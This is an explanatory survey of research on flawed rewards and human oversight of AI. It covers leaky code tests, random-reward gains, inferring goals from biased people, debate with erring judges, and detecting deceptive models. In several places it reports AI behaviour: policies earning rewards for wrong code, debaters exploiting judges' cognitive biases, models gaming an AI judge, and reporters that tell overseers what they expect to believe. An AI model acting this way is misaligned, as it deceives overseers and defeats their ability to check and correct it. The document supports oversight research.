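Tests for computer programs often miss mistakes, which gives a policy many chances to earn rewards for wrong code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measures how this affects training. It uses MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, an extended version with about a hundred more tests per exercise. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 exercises, with five runs using the original tests as the reward and five using the extra tests.

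The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but the models trained with the extra tests were only 0.20 points more accurate on other exercises (90 percent confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The share of rewards that went to programs failing the extra tests did not grow over 400 steps, or over 800 steps in two other models, though the check on one of those two could have missed a moderate rise.

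Faulty extra tests explain only part of the extra reward. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 48 percent were wrong. In about 12 percent of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra tests, so the training signal favored suspect programs in some groups.

The policy apparently had no general trick to learn from these rewards. The tests for each exercise miss different mistakes, unlike a judge that passes any answer containing a certain word. On the exercise that produced the most such rewards, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different from one another. Most of the typical wrong outputs also appeared in samples from the untrained models, which suggests that the tests were passing mistakes the policy already made. Where right and wrong programs passed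 in the same group, they received the same advantage, so training did not favor the wrong ones over the right ones.

These models were small, and training improved their accuracy on other MBPP exercises by less than three points, which left little room for a difference to appear. A more capable policy might exploit the tests in ways that these models did not.

A developer can find out before training where such tests are weak. Zhang took 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted well which exercises would receive the most false rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 exercises would remove about half of the false rewards.

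### The dispute over random rewards

According to the J rule, a policy should learn nothing from random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The first version of the paper also reported that rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label, which should have made the model worse, raised accuracy by 24.1 points. These gains often did not appear in other model families, such as Llama and OLMo.

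"Spurious Rewards: Rethinking Training Signals in RLVR" attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of a token (a unit of text). A common setting stops the probability from rising by more than a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches this limit at 0.6, but for a token at 0.85 the limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping holds back the rises of unlikely tokens more than those of likely ones. This strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it, and random rewards raised the share of answers that did this from 65 percent to over 90 percent.

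Wu and colleagues agree that clipping favors likely outputs, but argue that on MATH-500 these are memorized answers. Given the first 60 percent of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 3.8 percent of the time. On a benchmark published after the Qwen model, Qwen reproduced none of the problems. Random rewards also gave no reliable gain on arithmetic problems that Wu and colleagues newly generated, which further supports their explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports it too, identifying layers through which such training switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

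Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. Accuracy often rose when they turned clipping off. They argue that random rewards help strong models but not weak ones. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger model improved, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much.

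This doesn't rule out memorization, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama model and the model it learned from show signs of having seen MATH-500. Their mathematical argument is also incomplete. They calculate how much random rewards reduce the advantage that right answers should have, and find that the reduction is smaller for strong models. But in their formula the average reduction equals the whole advantage, whether the model is strong or weak. The calculation can explain why random rewards disturb a strong model less, but not why they would improve it.

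Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. In all of the explanations, the gains come from abilities or memories that the model already had, not from information in the random rewards about which answers are right. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is good. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing each result with a run on random rewards and testing on problems published after the model's release.

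## Inferring goals from people whose mistakes are predictable

Sometimes a developer has no verdicts to learn from and wants a system to infer a person's goals from their behavior, such as how they drive. This is called reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning, where the reward is a number for how much the person wants each outcome. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that some predictable mistakes reveal more about a person's goals than perfect behavior does. This goes further than saying that systematic errors are more informative than random ones, because it ranks some biased people above people who make no mistakes.

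### From choices to goals

Reward inference relies on Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal, after watching someone, is proportional to

probability of the goal beforehand × probability of the behavior if the person has that goal

The second factor requires a model of how people act on their goals. The usual model is the noisily rational person, who picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × value). If β is zero, the choices are random, and as β grows, the person almost always picks the best option. When there are two options, the better one has a probability of

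1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in value))

With a β of 1, the person chooses the better of two options 73 percent of the time if their values differ by 1 and 95 percent of the time if they differ by 3. The person's mistakes are random, but they become rarer as the difference in value grows.

Suppose a shopper passes a kiosk on the way to a bakery and has time for only one of them. She values the bakery at 4, and an observer wants to know whether she values the kiosk at 1 or 0. If she always makes the best choice, she goes to the bakery either way and the observer learns nothing. If she is short-sighted and considers only shops within a minute's walk, she stops at the kiosk if she values it at 1 and walks on if she values it at 0. An observer who knows she is short-sighted learns the answer from a single trip, which provides one bit of information if the two values were equally likely.

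Overoptimism can have the same effect. One of Chan and colleagues' examples is an icy grid with two rewards and a hole, where a person may slip sideways at any step. On some squares near the hole, a rational person steps away from it whichever reward they prefer. An overoptimistic person underrates the danger and heads for the reward they prefer, so an observer can tell which one it is.

### Which biases reveal more

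Chan and colleagues simulated their subjects because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true one. A rational planner values each situation by the formula

value = the highest, over all actions, of the expected (reward + γ × value of the next situation)

where γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count a little less. Each simulated bias changes one part of this calculation, and the researchers could vary its strength.

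| Bias | Change to the calculation |
|---|---|
| Noisy choice | The best action is only the most likely one |
| Misjudging control | Outcomes seem more certain, or more random, than they are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes, or bad ones, seem likelier than they are |
| Loss aversion | Losses and gains have different weights, and large amounts count for less than their full size |
| Caring about peaks | The best moment counts instead of the total |
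| Short-sightedness, in three forms | Later rewards count for too little or nothing |

An observer who knew the bias and its exact strength then applied Bayes' rule to the behavior. The researchers scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true goal. The fall in average log loss from its starting level measures how much information the behavior gives about the goal.

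In 20 randomly generated environments with 64 possible goals, every bias except loss aversion made 30 observed actions more informative than rational behavior at some strength. Strong optimism was the most informative, followed by believing that outcomes are much more random than they are, and then by noisy choice. This comparison favors the biases because it uses the most informative strength of each. At many other strengths, biased behavior was less informative than rational behavior.

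A driving simulation gave a similar result. The driver wanted to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the observer had to work out which of four weights the driver gave to speed. Identifying the weight takes 2 bits of information. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in the same way whatever the weight, so their behavior provided almost no information. Those who planned five steps ahead provided 0.8 bits. Those who planned three steps ahead provided 1 bit, because they left the road to overtake when speed mattered enough to them. The best drivers were therefore not the most informative, and Chan and colleagues suggest that people could deliberately act short-sightedly when demonstrating their goals to a robot.

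Although random errors usually destroy information, they can help an observer infer a person's goals, but only if the error rate depends on those goals in a regular way. Suppose one option is worth nothing to a person and another is worth either 1 or 3. A rational person always picks the second option, so their choices don't show which value is right. A noisily rational person with a β of 1 picks it 73 percent of the time if it is worth 1 and 95 percent if it is worth 3, so an observer who sees enough choices can tell which. A person who slips on one choice in ten, whatever the stakes, picks it 90 percent of the time in both cases, so their choices don't show which value is right either.

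### Assuming the wrong bias

Suppose the observer of the shopper also considers a third possibility, that she values the kiosk at 4 and the bakery at 1, and starts by giving all three equal probability. The shopper is short-sighted, values the kiosk at 1 and stops there. An observer who takes her for a noisily rational person with a β of 1 becomes 94 percent sure that the kiosk is her favorite, and the probability of her true values falls from 33 percent to 5 percent. A second visit makes the observer even more confident in the wrong answer and lowers the probability of her true values to about 0.2 percent.

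Chan and colleagues also found in simulations that treating a biased person as noisily rational could leave the observer with worse beliefs than ignoring the person's behavior. The harm from using a wrong model was much larger than the differences in inference between biases that were modeled correctly. But an approximate model often helped. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than those who assumed noisy rationality, and so did observers who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

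### Why behavior alone cannot separate goals from biases

An observer who doesn't know the bias might hope to infer it from the same behavior as the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, biases included. At least three explanations fit any behavior perfectly:

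- The person wants nothing in particular and would act this way whatever the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always fails.

Watching for longer doesn't help, because the argument already allows the observer to know what the person would do in every situation.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Applying the planner to the reward reproduces the behavior, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior. Each of the three explanations above adds only a few lines to that description, so all three are close to the minimum. It is plausible, though not proven, that a realistic explanation is longer, because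 it has to specify each bias in detail. For example, it would have to specify that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Favoring simple explanations also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behavior and takes only a few more lines to describe. Crowdsourced labels have a similar sign ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think Bob probably has the weaker cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that his cards are better. Seeing how she plays when she knows Bob's hand would help, but only if the observer already assumes something about how her goals relate to her actions.

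### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the impossibility result and ask which extra assumptions would be enough to infer a person's goals. They first assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still allows the reversed explanation, so they also assume either that the person is close to rational or that the observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks. Known goals serve as gold labels, because the observer can learn the person's biases from those tasks and then use them to infer goals in the others.

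The researchers tested this with 12 kinds of simulated people moving around grids, most of them with a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Half of the 12 kinds also chose partly at random. A neural network learned how each kind of person planned, and they used it to infer rewards. The table shows how well a perfect planner would do by pursuing the inferred reward, as a share of the best possible result.

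| Observer's model of the person | People who never choose at random | People who sometimes do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, calculated exactly | 96% | 48% |
| Rational, approximated by a network | 87% | 47% |
| Noisily rational, approximated by a network | 75% | 85% |
| Learned, with some goals known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned, starting from a rational model | 87% | 86% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 3% | 3% |

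The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without either assumption, the network predicted an optimal person's moves in new grids more accurately than the other methods (72 percent, against 64 percent for the version that started from a rational model), but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Accurate predictions of someone's behavior are therefore poor evidence that a system has inferred their goals correctly.

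Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is small compared with the accuracy lost by using a network instead of an exact calculation. That is true for people who never choose at random, but the exact calculation did much worse on people who sometimes do. In this test, overlooking a systematic bias did less harm than overlooking randomness. One likely reason is that a biased person often still reached the best reward, and knowing its location is enough for a high score.

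These results support the reply that modest assumptions can be enough, at least in simple simulations. They don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who also expect progress to come from adding assumptions. But assuming that people are close to rational is least safe on tasks they do badly, which is where an observer most needs to know their biases.

### How much a small error costs

No model of a person will be exactly right, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a tiny error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any model and any data with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost as the model predicts but for whom the inference fails in this way. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, which are a negligible share of everything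 the person might do.

Real people are unlikely to have biases that fit a particular data set so precisely. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition, strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the probability of a choice has a single smooth peak as the reward varies. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the person and the model

where c measures how sharp the peak is and the divergence measures how far the model's predicted choices differ from the person's. Halving the divergence halves the largest possible average error. This is compatible with the harm that Chan and colleagues found, because treating a short-sighted person as noisily rational is a large error to begin with.

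Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people steering a simulated lunar lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers shifted their model of the pilot from near-perfect play toward the way these people actually steered. The result is encouraging but narrow, because the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad.

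A person's mistakes may also change with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning to act well. They prove that these people's goals can be inferred reliably in some settings, and that no such guarantee is possible in others.

### Tests with language models

Developers who train chatbots on human preferences usually apply the noisily rational model with one β for every comparison. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model judge how likely each preference was to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowered β for the suspect ones. They simulated biased preferences on about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases. Before training on these preferences, the chatbot gave the unbiased answer 42.4 percent of the time.

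| Preferences for the biased answer | Unbiased answers after training, fixed β | Unbiased answers after training, adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

No fixed β can solve the problem. If three quarters of the preferences favor the biased answer, the model fits them by valuing the unbiased answer (ln 3)/β lower, so the unbiased answer ranks lower for every positive β. Varying β between preferences reverses the ranking only if β is more than three times as large for the unbiased preferences as for the biased ones.

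The method depends on the judge detecting the bias. The gain over a fixed β was more than 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85 percent accuracy, but at most 1 point for the four where its accuracy was close to chance. Horter and colleagues also used 20 known examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where they pointed the wrong way. They gave the biased preferences less weight but did not reverse them. The experiment therefore supports ignoring predictable errors more than learning from them, and much of the information about the right answers may have come from the judge.

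An AI system cannot always discover a user's bias by watching their choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, while the system sees the choices but not the outcomes. Suppose the user recognizes 75 percent of successes but mistakes 15 percent of failures for successes. An option that succeeds 60 percent of the time then seems to succeed 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 51 percent of the time. The user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 51 percent of the time, so the system cannot distinguish the two, however many choices it observes.

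The system can learn more by intervening. If the system makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user abandons that option, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In simulations, about 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate most biased users from unbiased ones. The language model Qwen3-4B, acting as the observer, reached an AUC of 0.92 with these interventions and performed near chance without them.

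This test works because confirmation bias grows with the user's confidence. It reveals nothing about a user with a fixed bias who mistakes some successes for failures but always recognizes a failure. Biechy and colleagues also consider 16 consecutive failures too disruptive for real users and say that systems should never fabricate outcomes to test people.

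## Debate with human judges who err in unknown places

Developers increasingly want to check work that no person can check in full, such as a research project that an AI agent carried out on its own. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise systems more capable than their overseers. One method is debate, which three researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018. Two AI models defend opposite answers to a question, and a human judge picks the winner.

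Suppose a debater, Alice, defends a claim by breaking it into smaller claims. Her opponent, Bob, picks one he thinks is false, and Alice breaks that one down too. They continue until they disagree about something a person can judge directly. Training rewards whoever wins. The method relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage.

The judge has to answer very few questions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number grows no faster than the logarithm of the size of the computation under dispute. This saves human time but makes each answer very important. If the judge gets the deciding question wrong, the wrong side wins, however sound the rest of the argument was.

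### Asking the judge again

Asking more people the same question averages out their random mistakes, but not a mistake that most of them share, such as belief in a popular myth. Copies of one AI judge help even less, because they mostly make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated Qwen3 judges on one benchmark.

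Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) describes a way to make debate tolerate some systematic mistakes. Irving, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, was one of the three researchers who proposed debate. He treats the human as an oracle, a box that answers questions without showing how. Each question has fixed probabilities for the possible answers, and the oracle draws a new answer each time the question is asked. Sampling enough answers removes the random error, but avoiding a systematic error requires asking different questions.

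Irving separates errors the developer knows how to locate from errors nobody knows how to locate. A developer can deal with the first kind directly. For example, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that judges favor the second speaker when debaters take turns, so a developer can have both speak at once. For the second kind, Irving assumes only that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, which could be any questions.

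### Letting one debater overwrite answers

In Irving's protocol, Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, can also change some of the human's answers. Before the debate, he chooses a rule that picks out at most a fraction ε of questions. Whenever the human is asked one of those questions during the debate, Bob can replace the answer with whatever he likes.

This protects against the human's mistakes because Bob can correct the wrong answers that Alice would need to win with a false claim, as long as they make up at most a fraction ε of the total. But Bob can also replace correct answers with false ones. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win only with an argument that holds up no matter which fraction ε of the answers Bob changes.

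*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a claim counts as true if a majority of the 99 papers on a subject, at least 50, support it. The human judges each paper, and ε is 10 percent of these 99 questions, so Bob can overwrite nine answers.

| Papers that really support the claim | Human's mistakes | Answers in favor | Answers in favor after Bob's changes | Result |
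|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | None | 66 | 57 | Alice wins, correctly |
| 50 | None | 50 | 41 | Alice loses, although the claim is true |
| 45 | Nine opposing papers counted as supporting | 54 | 45 | Alice loses, correctly |
| 66 | Nine supporting papers counted as opposing | 57 | 48 | Alice loses, although the claim is true |

The argument from 66 papers still holds after Bob's changes, but the argument from 50 fails if he changes a single answer. In the third row, the human's mistakes would have given Alice a false victory, and Bob prevents it. He doesn't need to know which nine answers are wrong, because only the count matters here.

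As the last row shows, a true claim needs at least 68 supporting papers to be sure of winning, because the human's mistakes and Bob's changes can both count against it. Under this rule, the protocol rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

Judge errors in unknown places are especially damaging to arguments in which every step is essential. If a conclusion depends on 20 deductions and ε is 10 percent of those steps, Bob can overwrite two of them, and one would be enough to break the argument. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people. In Irving's model, asking more people removes only random errors. Rephrasing helps with a systematic error only if the new wording doesn't mislead people in the same way.

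An argument with a wide margin is also easier to check. If Alice says that 66 papers support a claim that is false, at least 17 of them don't support it. Checking ten of the 66 at random exposes a false statement about 96 percent of the time. If she says that 50 do, there may be only one that doesn't, and ten random checks would find it 20 percent of the time. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Their protocol treats the human's verdict on each paper as correct, so it finds false statements efficiently but doesn't correct the human's errors.

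The number of checks depends on the margin and hardly at all on the length of the argument. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, tested a related method on computations that made up to 67 million calls to an oracle. A median of about 76 checks was enough. The oracle was a program that recognizes handwritten digits, so the test provides no evidence about human error.

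### Which questions count toward ε

In the example, ε is a share of the questions in the debate. It could instead be a share of the questions people normally answer, and Irving points out that the two can differ greatly. Suppose people are wrong on only 1 percent of everyday questions, all of them about the probability of rare events. Debaters could steer every argument toward such probabilities, and the human would be wrong on every question that mattered.

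If ε is a share of the questions in the debate, this steering breaks the assumption that the human is wrong on at most ε of them. If ε is a share of everyday questions, Bob can counter the steering by overwriting every answer about rare events. But he could then defeat any true claim that depends on those answers, even where the human was right.

Wei Dai made a similar objection in a comment on Irving's post. He imagined a debate about one particular computer program, with the human replaced by an oracle that can determine whether any program will eventually stop. The relevant questions are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob could overwrite the oracle's answers to all of them. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her answer without the oracle. Irving replied to Dai's other question, about how to set ε, but not to this example.

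Bob must commit to his rule in advance, but a list of every question he might overwrite would be impossibly long. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. For each question that comes up, Cliff decides whether Bob may overwrite the answer and is then reset so that earlier questions can't influence later decisions. Testing Cliff on randomly drawn questions shows whether he stays within the allowance. However, Cliff would have to work out much of his strategy before the debate began, which Irving acknowledges could be very hard.

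### Setting ε without an answer key

Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε for questions that have no known answers to compare with the human's. Irving gave two suggestions. The first is that, for some questions, a team of experts with more time can produce better answers, and comparing these with ordinary answers gives some idea of ε. This requires knowing which distribution of questions to sample from, which is also hard. The second, which Irving said "isn't amazing", is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly.

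The expert answers would serve as gold labels, and developers would need many of them. Even if the experts were always right, people would have to answer about 300 questions without a mistake to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that they are wrong on fewer than 1 percent. Mistakes that experts share with everyone else would not show up. The second suggestion finds the most protection that developers' resources allow, which may be less than they need.

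Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, argued that the theory needs a more detailed account of human error. Tiredness may produce mostly random mistakes, while manipulation produces mistakes in a particular direction. Research into human error could reveal where some errors occur, leaving fewer for ε to cover.

### People checking a model that is usually right

Experiments suggest that one common error among human judges is to follow the answers of the system they are checking. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

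Participants first gave the probability that each answer was right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new probability. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final probability. Half of the participants also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions. Participants with the guidance were right 73 percent of the time and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 without doing any research would have done slightly better than either group.

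The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict it and took this as confirmation. The guidance may have failed partly because it was poor. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of its suggestions would lead a nonexpert toward the right answer.

In an earlier experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was right 75 percent of the time on its own. People who chatted freely with it were right 69 percent of the time. People who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's own accuracy.

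A 2022 study found that people working with a model did better than the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data and found that, on factual questions, longer conversations were associated with less accurate answers. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. This improves the team's score as long as the person knows things the model doesn't, but it doesn't check the answers the person can't judge.

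These experiments tested simple aids. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead tested full debates, in which models answer each other. The debates covered little-known developments in science and technology, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 percent. A single model arguing for one answer, which was wrong half the time, did not help.

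Debate can therefore correct some mistaken beliefs, but the judges' 42 percent error rate is far above the small ε that Irving's protocol needs. The two rates are not quite comparable, because these judges decided whole disputes, whereas in the theory people answer only the simple questions at the end of a long breakdown. The experiment did not test the judges' accuracy on such questions.

### A judge's leaning and a judge's ability

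Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge who accepts too many wrong answers is unable to recognize them or too willing to say yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of how likely it is to be right. The impressions from right answers and from wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the judge accepts an answer when the impression is above a threshold.

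The distance between the centers of the curves, measured in standard deviations, is the judge's ability to discriminate. The position of the threshold is the judge's leaning:

- d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)
- c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A negative c means the judge leans toward accepting. The table compares three imaginary judges.

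| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ability (d′) | Leaning (c) | Youden's index (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Trusting | 97.7% | 50% | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.48 |
| Accepts three in four, whatever they are | 75% | 75% | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |

The trusting judge accepts half of the wrong answers but can tell right from wrong as well as the balanced judge. Its J is lower because J measures the information in the verdicts, and some information is lost when the judge applies a low threshold for accepting answers. A developer could recover that information by asking for a confidence rating with each verdict and counting only the more confident acceptances, but the third judge has no lost information to recover.

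Relying on judges' confidence works only if they tend to be more confident when they are right. Carro and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they kept only human verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61 to 75 percent, but only 28 percent of the verdicts remained.

Participants in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues tended strongly to side with the model, but they had some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose less when those answers were wrong. Someone who accepted every answer would have been just as accurate despite having no such ability (a d′ of zero), so a test of oversight should separately report judges' accuracy on the model's wrong answers.

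### Debaters who exploit the judge

The way debaters argue can also change which way a judge leans. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 68 debates about detective stories whose culprits were known. In 64 of them, one side tried to exploit a bias by arguing at greater length, using jargon or logical fallacies, or anchoring the judge on information given early. That side accused the real culprit half of the time and an innocent suspect the other half.

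Each of 369 people judged one debate. The manipulated style moved verdicts toward the side using it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect by itself. Because each style could help either side, the overall effect was to shift judges toward one speaker regardless of who was guilty.

Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The result therefore shows what a debater could gain by first testing arguments on imitation judges, which is a fair model of a debater trained to win. The experiment did not include debates in which both sides used the manipulated style, where the effects might cancel.

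Debaters can also adapt to a particular judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models tend to choose the position that matches the judge's stated outlook over the one they endorsed beforehand. Irving's ε would have to cover judges' errors on the questions such debaters choose to contest, so a survey of judges' ordinary mistakes would underestimate it.

### Training away the mistakes that reviewers notice

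Even without a debater who targets the judge, training on human approval discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those they miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this argument about plans to have AI agents do AI safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*.

Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 reports. Reviewers catch 81 of the 90 mistakes of one kind and none of the 10 of a second kind. If training eliminates the first kind, the reports are much better, but the reviewers catch none of the 10 mistakes that remain. The catch rate measured before training would badly overstate how well reviewers can check the trained model. If mistakes of the second kind also make reports look more convincing, training will reward them and make them more frequent.

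Bowkis and colleagues expect this to matter most for what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These tasks have no clear criteria, and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a more capable one. Debate breaks such a task into parts, but some of those parts may still be matters of judgment.

Combining the parts can also go wrong, because papers that share a mistaken assumption, like AI judges that err together, provide less evidence than the same number of independent papers. In the example of the 99 papers, a majority of 66 survives if Bob can overwrite only nine answers. But if 20 of those papers rely on one flawed method and the human doesn't recognize the flaw, all 20 answers will be wrong, and a false claim can win.

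This is a theoretical argument about what training should do, and debate could counteract part of the effect, because Bob is rewarded for pointing out mistakes that a reviewer would otherwise overlook. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 experiment by Google DeepMind, supports this on mathematics problems with an AI judge. A single model trained on the judge's scores learned to get high scores without solving the problems, and training two models to debate reduced this behavior. The researchers could measure the improvement only because the problems had known answers. For fuzzy tasks, Bowkis and colleagues propose using nonexperts as reviewers on questions that experts can grade, and having one team hide errors in a body of research for another to find.

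## Whether contradictions give a consistent liar away

A reviewer who can't check a model's answers against the truth can still check them against one another. If one answer puts a meeting on Monday and another puts the same meeting on Tuesday, at least one must be wrong, and the reviewer can see this without knowing the real date. Whether this check works on a model that deceives consistently depends on what "consistently" means.

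A model can lie consistently by following a fixed rule, such as reversing every answer, or by giving coherent answers, which don't contradict one another. A spy with a well-prepared cover story gives coherent answers, but there may be no rule that turns the story back into the truth.

If a liar follows a fixed rule, an investigator with some gold labels can use them to infer the rule and apply it to answers nobody has checked. But a test that looks only for contradictions passes any coherent set of answers, true or false, so it won't catch a liar whose answers are coherent.

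### Reversal, random lies and lies on one subject

Suppose an investigator knows only that a parcel is in Paris, London or Rome, and asks a model about each city. If the parcel is in Paris, a model that reverses every answer says no for Paris and yes for London and Rome. The parcel can't be in two cities, so the investigator knows that something is wrong. But if the parcel could only be in Paris or London, the reversed answers would be no and yes, which are consistent. A question about a known fact is a more direct test. If the model reverses either all its answers or none, asking whether Paris is in France shows which, and the investigator can then recover every true answer.

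A model that lies at random will sometimes contradict itself when asked the same question twice. If it lies with probability q, independently each time, its two answers to a yes-or-no question differ with probability 2q(1 − q). For a model that lies 10 percent of the time, this is 18 percent, so asking ten questions twice reveals at least one contradiction 86 percent of the time. However, an honest model that makes random mistakes at the same rate contradicts itself just as often, so contradictions show that some answers are wrong but not that the model is lying.

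A model that lies about only one subject is harder to catch. Suppose it denies that a factory leaked chemicals into a river. Its story about the leak can be coherent, but it may contradict the model's true answers on related subjects, such as why the fish downstream died. Gold labels help only if they cover the leak. Similarly, if crowd workers lie only on chosen items, gold labels must cover those items to help.

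### The human simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a model whose false answers would be even harder to detect. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts its developers can't observe. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show, and another, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is happening. The developers train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

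Two very different reporters, a direct translator and a human simulator, would do equally well in this training. The direct translator reports what the system's own predictions imply about the diamond. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a picture of it, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, and the human simulator says it is still there. If people made any mistakes in the training answers, training would favor the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

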